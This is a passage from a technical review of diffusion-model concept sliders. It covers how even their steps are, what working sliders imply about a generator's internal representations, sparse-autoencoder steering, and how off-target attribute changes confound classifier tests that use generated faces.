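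For measurement, the most useful comparison is between UniSlider and SliderEdit retrained on the same editor. UniSlider's steps are much more even, and its LPIPS distance from the original image falls at only 1.6 percent of steps, compared with 13.4 percent for SliderEdit. But the edit itself reverses about as often with UniSlider as with SliderEdit, 4.6 percent against 4.3. The retrained SliderEdit's range also extended beyond the editor's normal output into exaggerated edits, which may explain some of SliderEdit's unevenness.

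Two further tests separate the effects of training and remapping. A version of UniSlider trained only to return the original photograph at s = 0 did about three times worse on both reversals and evenness, even after remapping. When the researchers remapped the original SliderEdit with adaptive sampling, unevenness fell from 1.199 to 0.874, but reversals rose from 4.7 to 6.3 percent. Remapping places more images where the picture changes fastest, and on that slider the edit reversed in those same places.

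DreamSim was used in the loss, the remapping and the score, so the researchers repeated the test with TPIPS, a perceptual distance that none of the methods had used. Under TPIPS, remapping improved UniSlider's score by 9 percent, from 0.407 to 0.372, but SliderEdit's by only 1 percent, from 0.433 to 0.429, so much of SliderEdit's apparent improvement was specific to DreamSim.

### From editing to generation

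SlideBench and the UniSlider benchmark both test sliders that edit an existing picture, whereas the portrait experiment generates each picture from a prompt and a seed. Their rankings therefore don't show which generation slider is the most even. The earlier *SliderEdit* did test Concept Sliders for evenness on faces. Concept Sliders scored 0.180 and the best version of Zarei and colleagues' method scored 0.300, where higher means more even. But Concept Sliders first had to regenerate each photograph, so these scores are weak evidence of how even it is in normal use.

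The causes of unevenness do apply to generation sliders, since both kinds of slider scale an adapter that often has no training target for middle strengths. Adaptive sampling is the easiest method to apply to them, because it needs only a way to generate an image at any strength and a way to measure the distance between images. The midpoint penalties compare one model's predictions at three strengths, so they could also be used to train a generation slider, though these papers don't test that.

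UniSlider's loss would be harder to transfer. Training through the 50 steps of an ordinary diffusion run would take far more computation than training through four, and an editor with eight steps already gave less even results (1.038). A generation slider also lacks the natural upper end that an editor's normal output gives an editing slider, so someone has to choose where it stops before "halfway" means anything. That choice matters because a remapping based on perceptual distance would treat image damage as progress along the slider. *FlowSlider* shows such damage in an edit from autumn to winter, where doubling the update caused ringing and over-sharpening.

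Remapping is of little use for some generation sliders because they barely change the attribute. In the lighting test by Chen and colleagues, Gandikota and colleagues' method moved the light on Stable Diffusion XL by only 4 percent of its natural range.

### Equal steps in which quantity?

A slider whose equal steps produce equal changes in DreamSim distance is an interval scale for that distance, but whether it is one for anything else has to be tested. In *UniSlider*, 15 people saw a photograph with two edits of it and chose the edit that had changed more. Their 538 judgments gave a scale of perceived change, which had a correlation of 0.86 with DreamSim distance and 0.74 with plain pixel error. A straight line through the DreamSim distances therefore leaves about a quarter of the variation in perceived change unexplained (1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26).

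That study also measured how much the image had changed, rather than how much of a named attribute it showed. In one of the paper's own failures, the instruction was to inflate a ball. The second image had changed by exactly the amount expected from an even slider, but only because a white patch on the ball had turned red. The ball was still flat, so a viewer would see a dead zone in the slider.

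Equal steps in appearance will often be unequal steps in age. A face may change less visibly between 20 and 45 than between 60 and 80, when the hair whitens and deep wrinkles form. Five portraits at equal DreamSim steps might then show people of 20, 45, 60, 71 and 80. If the classifier's label flips at the middle portrait, that is halfway through the visible change but two-thirds of the way through the years. Portraits at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 would be equally spaced in age but not in appearance. Both spacings are legitimate, but a slider can't in general provide both, so a researcher who wants to report a threshold in years has to calibrate the slider in years.

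The rescaling that Chen and colleagues used to make their sliders comparable comes closest to this, because it relies on measurements of the attribute itself. For their appearance sliders, they looked for the strength with an average effect of 0.6 natural ranges. If the response dipped as strength increased, they held the curve at its highest value so far to keep the dip from disrupting the search. They set the resulting strength as slider value 1 and scaled all other values in proportion.

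This calibration sets only the end of the scale. Suppose the response at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0.05, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.60, and the chosen effect is 0.35. The held curve stays at 0.10 from strength 2 to 3 and then rises to 0.60, so it reaches 0.35 at strength 3.5. A slider value of 0.5 then means half that strength, 1.75, where the response is about 0.09, a quarter of the chosen effect. Calibrating the middle as well would require inverting the whole curve, as in the worked example, and either repeating this for each prompt and seed or showing that the curves are similar enough to share. Chen and colleagues used four calibration scenes and list calibration that adapts to the content as an open problem.

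For age, the researcher would also need a measurement in years that doesn't depend on the generator or the classifier under test. An age-estimating network could provide one, but with some error. If its estimates have a random error of 6 years, averaging 36 portraits reduces the error of the mean to 1 year. In a single sequence, though, two portraits that are really 5 years apart would appear in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time, so false reversals would mix with real ones. Averaging also wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to add ten years for grey hair. Checking for that bias requires faces of known age or human judgments.

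Many attributes, such as smiling, have no unit like the years used for age, but people can say which of two smiles is broader. Statistical models can turn many such comparisons into a scale, as *UniSlider* did for the size of an edit. Equal gaps on that scale represent equal differences only if the model's assumptions about how people make errors hold. People also have to compare the smiles rather than the whole pictures.

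Researchers often don't need equally spaced steps. They can measure the age of each portrait and plot the classifier's score against it, using the slider only to produce faces of many ages. Dead zones then appear as clusters of points, and jumps appear as gaps that need more portraits. Reversals don't distort the age axis, because a face measured at 45 is plotted at 45 whatever slider value produced it.

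## What a slider shows about the generator it was trained on

Researchers sometimes treat a working slider as evidence about the generator itself. Gandikota and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion XL has a latent capability to produce better pictures than it does by default, and that sliders can unlock it. The reasoning behind such claims has three steps:

- A small adapter is enough to control an attribute.
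- An adapter that small can add very little to the generator.
- The generator must therefore have represented the attribute already.

A generator can represent age in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it can produce both old and young faces given suitable input. In the strong sense, something inside it tracks age, and changing that changes the face. A slider could work in a generator that represents age only in the weak sense, by making many small adjustments that together produce an older face.

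The first premise holds for many attributes, since rank-4 and even rank-1 adapters can change a person's age or smile. The second premise is more doubtful.

### How much a small adapter can add

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) relied on a similar argument in *Generative Models*. They trained LoRAs that make an image generator output a map of the scene, such as its depth or the direction each surface faces, instead of a picture. For Stable Diffusion, 250 labeled images and an adapter with 0.04 percent as many weights as the model were enough. They deliberately kept the training small, because after extensive fine-tuning they couldn't have told whether the generator already had the depth information or had just learned it.

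Better generators also gave more accurate maps, which suggests that the accuracy didn't come from the adapter alone. The method worked on a version of StyleGAN-XL trained on faces, but failed on a version that was trained on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, and produced poor images. The measured errors don't separate success from failure as clearly, though. The shading maps from the ImageNet version count as a failure with an error of 0.0119, while those from Stable Diffusion count as a success with 0.0118.

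Even 0.04 percent of Stable Diffusion's parameters is roughly 400,000 numbers, which take up about as much storage as a few compressed photographs. To test how much a LoRA can add, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, first trained a text-to-image model on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They replaced the usual CLIP text encoder with one trained only on text. They then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings.

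The adapted model imitated the artists well. It scored 0.34 on a measure of style similarity, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, and people preferred its style in 76 percent of comparisons. Some art probably remained in the training data. A manual check of 10,000 filtered images found no paintings but about 70 images with other art, such as sculptures. Given that sample, the full set could still contain up to about 2,700 paintings. That is very few compared with the art in Stable Diffusion's training data, so the adapter must have contributed to the imitation.

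Ren and colleagues suggest that photographs may already contain the foundations of visual style. When they traced which training images most influenced pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. The generator may have supplied the colors and shapes, and the adapter may have learned a new way to combine them. So a small adapter that works is weak evidence that the generator had already learned the whole attribute.

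### Where the information comes from

The information in the training signal is a better guide to what a slider shows about its generator than the size of the adapter. When a slider is trained on opposed prompts, the frozen generator computes every prediction in the target, and the user supplies only the prompts and the guidance value η. If the generator responded identically to "old person" and "young person", the target would contain no contrast to learn.

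This supports the conclusion without the premise about size, because a full-size set of trainable weights would also learn only the generator's own contrast, and *FreeSliders* uses that contrast with no adapter. But it supports the conclusion mainly in the weak sense, which anyone could check by comparing pictures generated from the two prompts. It also holds only at moderate strengths, because a strong slider can push a picture beyond anything the generator would make from either prompt.

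An age slider applies the same change to the weights for every seed and prompt. It works across many of them, so the generator seems to handle age similarly in those cases.

A working slider doesn't show where in the generator an attribute is stored, because changes elsewhere might produce the same effect. Chiu and colleagues made age sliders by changing only the text encoder, while Gandikota and colleagues changed the diffusion network. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes steering Stable Diffusion through features of its text encoder.

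A slider trained on image pairs is weaker evidence of what the generator already represented, because the pairs add outside information. Each "after" picture shows what the change should look like, so an eye-size slider may have learned the change from the pairs. Likewise, the sliders copied from StyleGAN show that Stable Diffusion can learn those changes from examples, but not that it already had matching internal directions.

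Other methods fall between these cases. A formula for lighting direction contains no example of a lit room, so the light's appearance has to come from the generator. *SliderSpace* starts from the generator's pictures but finds its directions in CLIP, so the directions reflect what CLIP can distinguish as well as what the generator can produce. Instruction sliders such as *SliderEdit* learn from the editing model's own predictions, so they resemble sliders trained on opposed prompts.

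### When a slider fails

A slider can fail because it was trained poorly, even when the generator can produce the attribute. This probably happened to the text-trained lighting adapter on FLUX.1-dev, since *FreeSliders* could move the light on the same model.

A failure can also come from the prompts. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they changed the model's internal activations, or gave it an exaggerated color value, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps onward.

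None of these methods worked before that point, so the interventions were probably using an ability the model had learned in training. In a similar test on photographs of celebrities, prompts still failed to produce women with hats after 2 million training steps, but changing the activations produced them. These tests used small models and simple combinations of attributes, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the same holds for large generators.

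If the hypothesis is right, a slider trained on opposed prompts could miss an ability that the generator has but the prompts fail to elicit. Training on image pairs might bring out that ability, but it might also add one the generator lacked, and a working slider would look the same in either case.

### The hand and repair sliders

Gandikota and colleagues' best evidence for a hidden ability comes from a slider for hands. One side of its prompt pair asked for realistic hands with five fingers, and the other described badly drawn hands with misplaced fingers. They made 150 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and 150 with the slider added, using the same prompts and seeds. Several raters judged whether each picture had distorted fingers, a wrong number of fingers or no problem. By majority vote, 62 percent of the pictures made without the slider had distorted hands, compared with 22 percent of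 those made with it.

The drop of 40 percentage points is uncertain by about 10 points either way at this sample size, so it is too large to be sampling error. The slider was trained without any pictures of hands, so the improvement had to come from the generator.

It is less clear how hidden the ability was. The hands were already acceptable in 38 percent of the pictures made without the slider, so the slider made an existing outcome more common. Gandikota and colleagues don't compare the slider with adding the same words to the prompt, which might have helped as much. The rating form also had no option for hands that had become smaller or partly hidden, and such changes would lower the count even if the hands were drawn no better.

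The repair slider targets distortion in general. Raters saw 300 pairs of pictures, each with and without the slider, in random left-right order. They chose the one with fewer flaws and typed a reason. After removing answers with generic reasons such as "more realistic", the researchers kept 250 pairs, and raters preferred the slider's picture in 80.39 percent of them. (The paper's appendix gives the same percentage for all 300 pairs.)

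FID scores were nevertheless better in the opposite direction. Gandikota and colleagues point to earlier findings that FID and human judgment can disagree. Alternatively, the slider may produce tidier pictures than those in FID's reference set, and people could prefer them even though they are statistically less like that set. The ratings show that Stable Diffusion XL can make pictures with fewer visible flaws, but not that these are closer to real photographs. Both studies are from 2023, so their error rates don't describe current generators.

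### Reading directions from activations

A more direct way to study what a generator represents is to examine the numbers it computes while making ordinary pictures. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. For the activations h that one layer computes at one location in the image, it calculates

z = φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where φ sets many of the values to zero. A common training loss is

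loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The list z is much longer than h, but the penalty λ keeps most of z's entries at or near zero. Each entry zᵢ is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the images that activate it most. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, a column of W_dec. To see how that direction changes the picture, researchers add ρ · dᵢ to h, where ρ sets the strength.

A trained slider doesn't show whether the generator's activations already distinguished red cloth from other cloth before any training to change a color, or in which layer and part of the image they did so. Researchers can learn both from a feature that is active on red cloth but not on other cloth.

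A feature that detects an attribute may not control it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities in language models. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2. LoRA scored 0.615 on steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a similar gap in four models. For the features ranked highest by one common score, the score was typically 130 to 400 times the actual steering effect, and 21 to 50 percent of the effects had the opposite sign.

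*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features found with a text query also control what an image generator produces. The method compares a query such as "red dress" with the image patches that activate each feature, then adds the best-matching feature's direction to the model's activations where the dress appears. On 1,000 edits, the best sets of features achieved 78 to 86 percent of the gain from a reference direction. That direction came from comparing the activations for the original prompt with those for a prompt describing the finished edit.

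These figures use whichever strength worked best for each edit. Even a random direction might improve the score at one of several strengths, and the benchmark doesn't include random directions for comparison. Failing to find a sparse autoencoder feature for an attribute also doesn't show that the generator lacks that attribute. One of the 150 autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained reconstructed the activations almost perfectly while using only 1.5 percent of its features.

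Researchers can also train a direction in the activations instead of finding one. *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) describes concept vectors trained for four frozen generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, and reports that the vectors control attributes almost linearly. As with sliders, what these vectors show about the generator depends on the source of their training signal.

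### CASL compared with Concept Sliders

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *CASL*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a face generator, then train a linear map from its features to a change in the activations. The map's loss uses CLIP to compare the edited picture with a description such as "smiling face". For each attribute, they keep the feature with the largest weight and vary its strength. The features come from the generator, but the choice of feature for smiling and its effect on the picture depend partly on CLIP.

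They measure the result with the editing precision ratio, the average change in the target attribute's classifier score divided by the average change in all the other attributes' scores. A ratio below 1 means the other attributes changed more on average than the target. They repeated the test with four classifiers. Each cell gives the ratio for CASL, then for Concept Sliders.

| Attribute | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
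|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 / 0.95 | 3.24 / 1.33 | 3.63 / 1.24 | 2.37 / 1.64 |
| Big nose | 1.06 / 1.04 | 1.26 / 1.38 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.57 / 1.27 |
| Young | 1.82 / 0.94 | 1.80 / 1.07 | 1.65 / 1.00 | 1.20 / 1.33 |
| Beards | 2.16 / 0.92 | 1.95 / 1.11 | 2.10 / 1.23 | 1.18 / 1.17 |

CASL's advantage for smiling holds with every classifier, but its advantage for the other attributes shrinks or reverses with some classifiers. With VGG16 as the classifier, reconstructing the photograph without any edit scored 0.91 for a big nose, slightly more than CASL. He et al. advise comparing ratios only within one classifier. The main results use 32 images per attribute.

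The set-up also put the sliders at a disadvantage. CASL ran on a generator made for faces, while the sliders ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general text-to-image model. For the sliders, He and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 32, 64, 96 and 128, though *FreeSliders* uses a default range of −3 to 3. The smile slider's LPIPS distance from the original was 0.487, about eight times what Gandikota and colleagues reported for age, so the pictures had probably changed in many ways besides the smile. The comparison therefore doesn't show that directions found in activations are generally more precise than trained ones.

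In another of their tests, the top feature for smiling identified smiling faces with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The top 16 features together reached 99 percent. Information about smiling was therefore spread over several features, even though changing one was enough to produce a smile.

### Controls for a trained direction

Sliders need controls similar to those used for probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's internal activations. A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, so researchers also train it on arbitrary labels. If it does as well on those, its success is weak evidence about the model being studied.

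**Random directions.** A researcher can replace the slider's correction with random ones of the same size at every layer. If these also raise the estimated age, the age estimator may be reacting to damage in the picture. Random corrections may change the picture less than a trained one does, so the researcher should also compare them at equal LPIPS distance. A slider no better than a random direction would have a 1 in 51 chance of raising the estimated age more than all of 50 random directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes such a test with up to 50 random directions in language models. Gandikota and colleagues report no such test for their sliders.

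**Shuffled and arbitrary pairs.** For opposed prompts, the researcher can reverse the contrast for some preservation words. In the earlier two-number example, the contrast between old and young was (0.5, 0.1) for men and (0.5, −0.1) for women. Reversing it for women gives a sum of (0, 0.2), which has no age component. If a slider trained on this target still makes people look older, the effect doesn't come from the intended contrast.

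For image pairs, the closest equivalent to arbitrary labels is an invented change, such as adding the same made-up symbol to every "after" face. If the adapter learns the symbol from six pairs as easily as it learns eye size, the eye-size slider is poor evidence that the generator already represented eye size. *Concept Sliders* includes neither test.

Training the same slider from several random seeds helps separate the generator's associations from accidents of training. If every version adds glasses to old faces, the cause is probably the generator or the prompts; if only one does, it is probably that training run. Researchers should compare the pictures rather than the weights, because separately trained adapters can have nearly perpendicular weights and still do the same thing. Park and colleagues repeated their training five times. Xu and colleagues averaged over three seeds used to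 generate pictures, which doesn't show whether a newly trained autoencoder would contain the same features.

Slider researchers' most common control is to test a slider on unseen prompts. Gandikota and colleagues show examples on new prompts, and Chen and colleagues measured their sliders on new scenes. Success shows that the adapter learned more than a response to its training prompt, but a slider that had learned the attribute from image pairs could also pass.

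**A generator without the attribute.** The most informative control would train the same slider on a generator whose training images lacked the attribute. An age slider trained on opposed prompts should fail there, and how well one trained on image pairs works would show how much the pairs contribute. The experiment by Ren and colleagues comes closest, but training their generator took 11,432 GPU hours. Where developers release early checkpoints, those saved before the generator learned the attribute could serve as a substitute that takes less computation. Park and colleagues used such checkpoints of their small models to find when interventions began to work.

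## Conditions for using slider images as measurements

To state the portrait experiment formally, write G(s, p, n) for the picture that the generator makes at slider value s from prompt p and seed n, and R for the probed system's response, here a trustworthiness score between 0 and 1. The researcher compares a low slider value s₀ with a high one, s₁:

observed effect = average over prompts and seeds of [R(G(s₁, p, n)) − R(G(s₀, p, n))]

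This is a sound estimate of what moving the slider does to the score, because the researcher chooses the slider value and holds the prompt, seed and settings fixed. Calling it the effect of age takes a further assumption, that nothing else in the pictures changed the score. If something else did, and the effects simply add up, then

observed effect = target effect + Σₖ (change in attribute k × effect of attribute k)

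where k runs through the off-target attributes. The sum is the bias.

Suppose an age slider also changes 10 percent of the faces from female to male, and the classifier's score is 0.30 higher for men than for women but does not depend on age. The target effect is 0 and the bias is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the experiment would wrongly attribute an effect of 0.03 to age.

Making more images would only make the false effect look more certain. The score rises by 0.30 in one slider sequence out of ten and stays the same in the rest, so the average rise is 0.03 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.09. With 100 sequences, the standard error is 0.009, so the false effect is more than three standard errors from zero, and with 1,000 sequences it would be more than ten. Plotting the individual differences would be more useful, because it would show about 90 sequences out of 100 at zero and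 10 at 0.30, an odd pattern for an effect of age. But the plot would not reveal the problem if the slider made every face slightly more masculine.

Bias can also hide a real effect. If the classifier lowered its score by 0.03 for old faces, the shift toward men would cancel the drop exactly and the experiment would show no effect.

The formula is only approximate when attributes interact. Suppose the slider adds glasses to 20 percent of the faces, and glasses raise the score by 0.20 on old faces but not on young ones. The added glasses contribute 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the observed effect. A researcher who tested glasses only on young faces would find no effect and subtract nothing.

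### When the target attribute can change alone

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, set out what must hold before a researcher can credit one feature of an image with an effect. They call the feature of interest T and all other features that influence the response U. Their separability assumption is that the response depends on the image only through T and U, and that two further requirements hold:

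- U does not determine T, so fixing all the other features still leaves T free to vary.
- T does not determine any part of U, so changing T does not by itself change the other features.

They prove that any value of U that can occur must then be able to occur with every value of T. For example, if glasses were the only other feature that mattered, young and old faces would both have to be possible with glasses and without them.

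The assumption can't hold when no picture could show the required combination. If the researcher counts wrinkles, grey hair and all other visible signs of age as part of U, then U determines T, and age can't vary while U stays fixed. Counting these signs as part of the target avoids the problem, but the result is then about all of them together. The second requirement can fail for the same reason. Long hair worn loose covers the ears, so a slider for that hairstyle can't keep the ears visible, however well it is trained.

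A failure is merely practical when suitable pictures could exist but the slider doesn't make them. Many old people don't wear glasses, so a slider that adds glasses with age has a fault that better training might fix. Statistical adjustment might also work if the slider leaves some old faces without glasses. If it adds them to every old face, the researcher can't separate age from glasses and needs different images.

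Imai and Nakamura applied their approach to 9,316 photographs of protests to test whether a night-time setting makes a protest look more violent. Night-time photographs got higher violence ratings (the correlation was 0.213), but they were also more likely to show fire, smoke and police. To adjust for such features without listing them, Imai and Nakamura had Stable Diffusion reproduce each photograph and recorded the 16,384 numbers in its latent grid just before decoding. They then trained a neural network to extract whatever in these numbers helped predict the ratings, and used the result to adjust the comparison between day and night.

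The estimated effect of night fell by more than half. Imai and Nakamura had expected a small effect, because someone could turn a night scene into a day scene without changing the violence in it. The result is encouraging, but nobody knows the true effect, so the test can't show how much confounding remains.

The generator computes the latent grid when it makes a slider image, so nothing has to be reproduced to obtain it. However, the adjustment is sensitive to the network's size. In a simulation with strong confounding and a true effect of 1, the average absolute error was 1.7 with a network of suitable size and 3.3 with an oversized one. An oversized network can retain information that only identifies the treatment, which leaves few comparable images between the two treatment groups.

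### Generated faces as tests of classifiers

Researchers were testing classifiers with generated images before diffusion sliders existed. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, examined a classifier that detects smiles with 89 percent accuracy. They trained a GAN on the same collection of celebrity photographs, CelebA, and found a direction in its input space for each attribute, such as "young" or "heavy makeup". To find a direction, they fitted a linear classifier to the GAN inputs that corresponded to 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it. Their main measure was

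score sensitivity = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

where z is the GAN's input, d is the attribute's direction and f is the smile score. This is the observed effect from the portrait experiment, with a GAN direction in place of a slider.

Several directions changed the smile score, although the mouths looked nearly the same to the researchers. Denton and colleagues gave two possible explanations for a large sensitivity, which are the two terms of the bias formula: the classifier responds to the named attribute, or the direction changes something else that the classifier responds to.

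To guard against the second explanation, they fitted each direction to faces with and without the attribute, keeping the share of smiling faces the same in both groups. They did the same for the share of faces labeled male. This keeps a makeup direction from becoming a smile direction just because celebrities with makeup smile more often. Adding makeup still sometimes changed the hair or removed a beard, so a change in the smile score along that direction could come from the makeup, the hair or the beard.

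Denton and colleagues also defined a measure of how much people see attribute k change when a researcher moves along the direction for another attribute. The bias formula requires this quantity, but they left the study with human raters to future work and relied on their own inspection of the images.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, made human ratings central to their study of why gender classifiers make more errors on some faces than on others. They used StyleGAN2 to generate 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, called transects. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

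The researchers had people rate 5,000 random faces and used the ratings to find a direction for each attribute. These directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore removed from each direction the part that would change the other attributes. For example, suppose each face is described by two numbers, the second of which is its gender score, and the hair direction is (0.8, 0.6). Moving one unit along this direction changes the gender score by 0.6. Setting the second number to zero gives (0.8, 0), which still changes hair length but not the gender score. The correction depends on the accuracy of the linear model behind the scores, and the generator still often added beards when the researchers lengthened men's hair.

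They therefore had people annotate all 8,000 transect images as well. Five annotators rated each image on each of eight scales: gender, skin color, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake the picture looked. Including those for the first 5,000 faces, the researchers collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, for about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. They treated the annotators' judgment as correct wherever it differed from what the generator was supposed to produce. In one set, for example, people saw a man where the method had aimed for a woman.

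Removing images that looked fake or were ambiguous in skin color, hair length or gender left 5,713 images. This made the groups clearer but broke up some of the matched sets. It also removed androgynous faces, on which a gender classifier is probably most likely to fail.

They then related the classifier's errors to the annotated attributes by regression. In its simplest form, this is

error = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · attributeⱼ + noise

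The coefficient βⱼ estimates the effect of attribute j with the other attributes held fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for this interpretation: the linear form must fit reasonably well, the model must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out attributes that attribute j influences. The last condition corresponds to the second requirement of separability. If a smile slider narrows the eyes, adjusting for narrowed eyes removes part of the smile's effect.

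On the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portrait photographs of politicians from Africa and Scandinavia, both classifiers tested by Balakrishnan and colleagues made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. On the generated faces, however, skin color had a negligible effect on the error rate, while gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair all affected it. The researchers attribute the difference to the photographs, in which almost no light-skinned woman has short hair, so an error caused by short hair can look like one caused by dark skin.

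That explanation is plausible, but the generated faces also had a confounder. When the method changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. These could have helped the classifiers recognize dark-skinned women in particular, hiding a real bias involving skin color. The researchers noticed the earrings only after annotation, so the regression could not adjust for them. Similarly, longer hair hardly changed the classifiers' error rate for men, perhaps because the method also added beards, which made them easier to recognize as men.

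### Searching for whatever moves the score

Denton and Balakrishnan chose a small number of attributes in advance. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents DiffEx, which searches a long list of attributes for those that most affect a classifier. A vision-language model writes the list, ordered from general attributes such as "beard" to specific ones such as "goatee". The editing tool LEDITS++ applies each attribute to sample images with Stable Diffusion XL. DiffEx averages the classifier's score over the edited images for each attribute, keeps the attributes with the highest averages and tries their subtypes next.

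Adding glasses consistently lowered the "young" score from a classifier of perceived age. Adding a collar made a cat-versus-dog classifier more likely to choose "dog", possibly because collars were more common on dogs than on cats in its training photographs. Findings like this are useful because few people would have thought to test for a collar.

Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to compare original and edited images for ten bird attributes and ten face attributes. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that nothing unrelated changed, the average rating was 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces. These ratings are only slightly above the midpoint, which suggests that raters often saw unrelated changes, although Kazimi and colleagues describe the result as minimizing them. They do not adjust the classifier's scores for these changes, and they acknowledge that entangled edits may confound the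 results.

In a second study, 35 people chose which of four attributes best explained an edited bird image. They were right 88 percent of the time with DiffEx, 77 percent with an earlier GAN method and 53 percent with heat maps. However, the DiffEx images came with the attribute's name, so this comparison is weak evidence that its edits were clearer.

Searching also makes confounding worse. Suppose the attributes named in 100 edits all have the same true effect on a classifier's score, but each edit has different side effects. The edits whose side effects raise the score most will rank first, so the top of the list will overstate the effects of the named attributes. A researcher can reduce this problem by retesting the top candidates on new images with a different editing method. For faces, the age classifier and Stable Diffusion XL may also share some errors, because both rely on CLIP.

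### Facial expressions made with FLUX and LoRA

When images are used to probe people, researchers can ask them what they see besides the intended attribute. Hareli and David (2026) did this in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, using images made with FLUX.1-dev. They trained rank-4 LoRAs on photographs of posed expressions, with 15 photographs for each combination of emotion and gender. These adapters produce a named expression and do not work as sliders, but their images could also differ in unintended ways.

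The first study used 72 images of happy, sad and neutral faces of thin, average-weight and heavier people. Each of 606 participants saw one image, rated the person's emotion, weight and age, and judged whether the picture looked real. The ratings clearly reflected the intended differences. For example, the average weight estimate was 161 pounds for the thin group, 203 for the average-weight group and 224 for the heavier group.

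Apparent age also changed, from 29.0 years for thin people to 34.2 for average-weight people and 36.3 for heavier people. Happy faces looked 30.8 years old on average, and sad ones 34.7. Hareli and David regard these differences as a sign of realism because studies of real people have found similar ones. They also note that all the groups fall within the same broad age range.

In a study of weight alone, the 7.3-year age difference is a confounder. If raters judged a person 0.02 points more competent for each additional year of apparent age, this difference would add about 0.15 points to the estimated effect of weight.

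The first study used different faces in each condition, so some of these differences may have come from the faces themselves. For the second study, Hareli and David made 96 images of 24 characters, showing each character as happy, sad, angry and neutral. They used an expression editor and a face-swapping tool to keep each character recognizable. Among 736 new participants, happy faces no longer looked younger overall. The difference in perceived age between weight groups remained, at 4.7 years between thin and heavier women and 9.7 years between thin and heavier men. Matching the faces across expressions could not have removed this difference, because each character appeared at only one weight.

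Another 731 people rated further qualities of the same 96 images. Each expression scored highest on its intended emotion, but the expressions also differed in other ways:

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Neutral | Sad | Happy | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion | 4.11 | 5.13 | 4.58 | 4.27 |
| Intensity | 2.20 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 4.27 |
| Naturalness | 3.97 | 2.91 | 4.11 | 2.22 |

An experiment comparing reactions to the happy and angry faces would therefore also compare natural-looking expressions with less natural ones. The generator may not be the cause, since people also rate posed anger in ordinary photographs as less genuine than posed happiness, but the difference in naturalness could still affect the result.

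Hareli and David screened their images with Py-Feat, a program that classifies facial expressions, before showing them to people. They edited each image until the program gave the intended emotion a likelihood of at least 95 percent. This filter is reasonable for a study with human participants, but it would be a poor one for testing an emotion classifier because it selects the faces that such programs classify most easily.

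### Ambiguous images and category boundaries

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared people and classifiers on the same generated images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make animals between a duck and a rabbit by mixing the text vectors for the two prompts:

text vector = (1 − α) · "a duck" + α · "a rabbit"

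Here α is the mixing ratio, not an adapter strength. The 300 images covered five ratios from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance settings, with ten seeds for each combination. Nineteen people saw every image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images.

For each person and classifier, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers:

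P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (α − b)))

The boundary b is the mixing ratio at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the answers change there. The full model also allows for occasional mistakes. The table gives the average boundary for people and three of the classifiers.

| Guidance | People | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.400 | 0.427 | 0.362 |
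| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.419 | 0.455 | 0.418 |
| 15 | 0.485 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.464 |

All eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower ratio than people did, at every guidance setting. Another 20 people judged images between an elephant and a rabbit, and the gap was smaller for those images. AlexNet, the oldest classifier, leaned toward "elephant" there, while most of the others leaned toward "rabbit".

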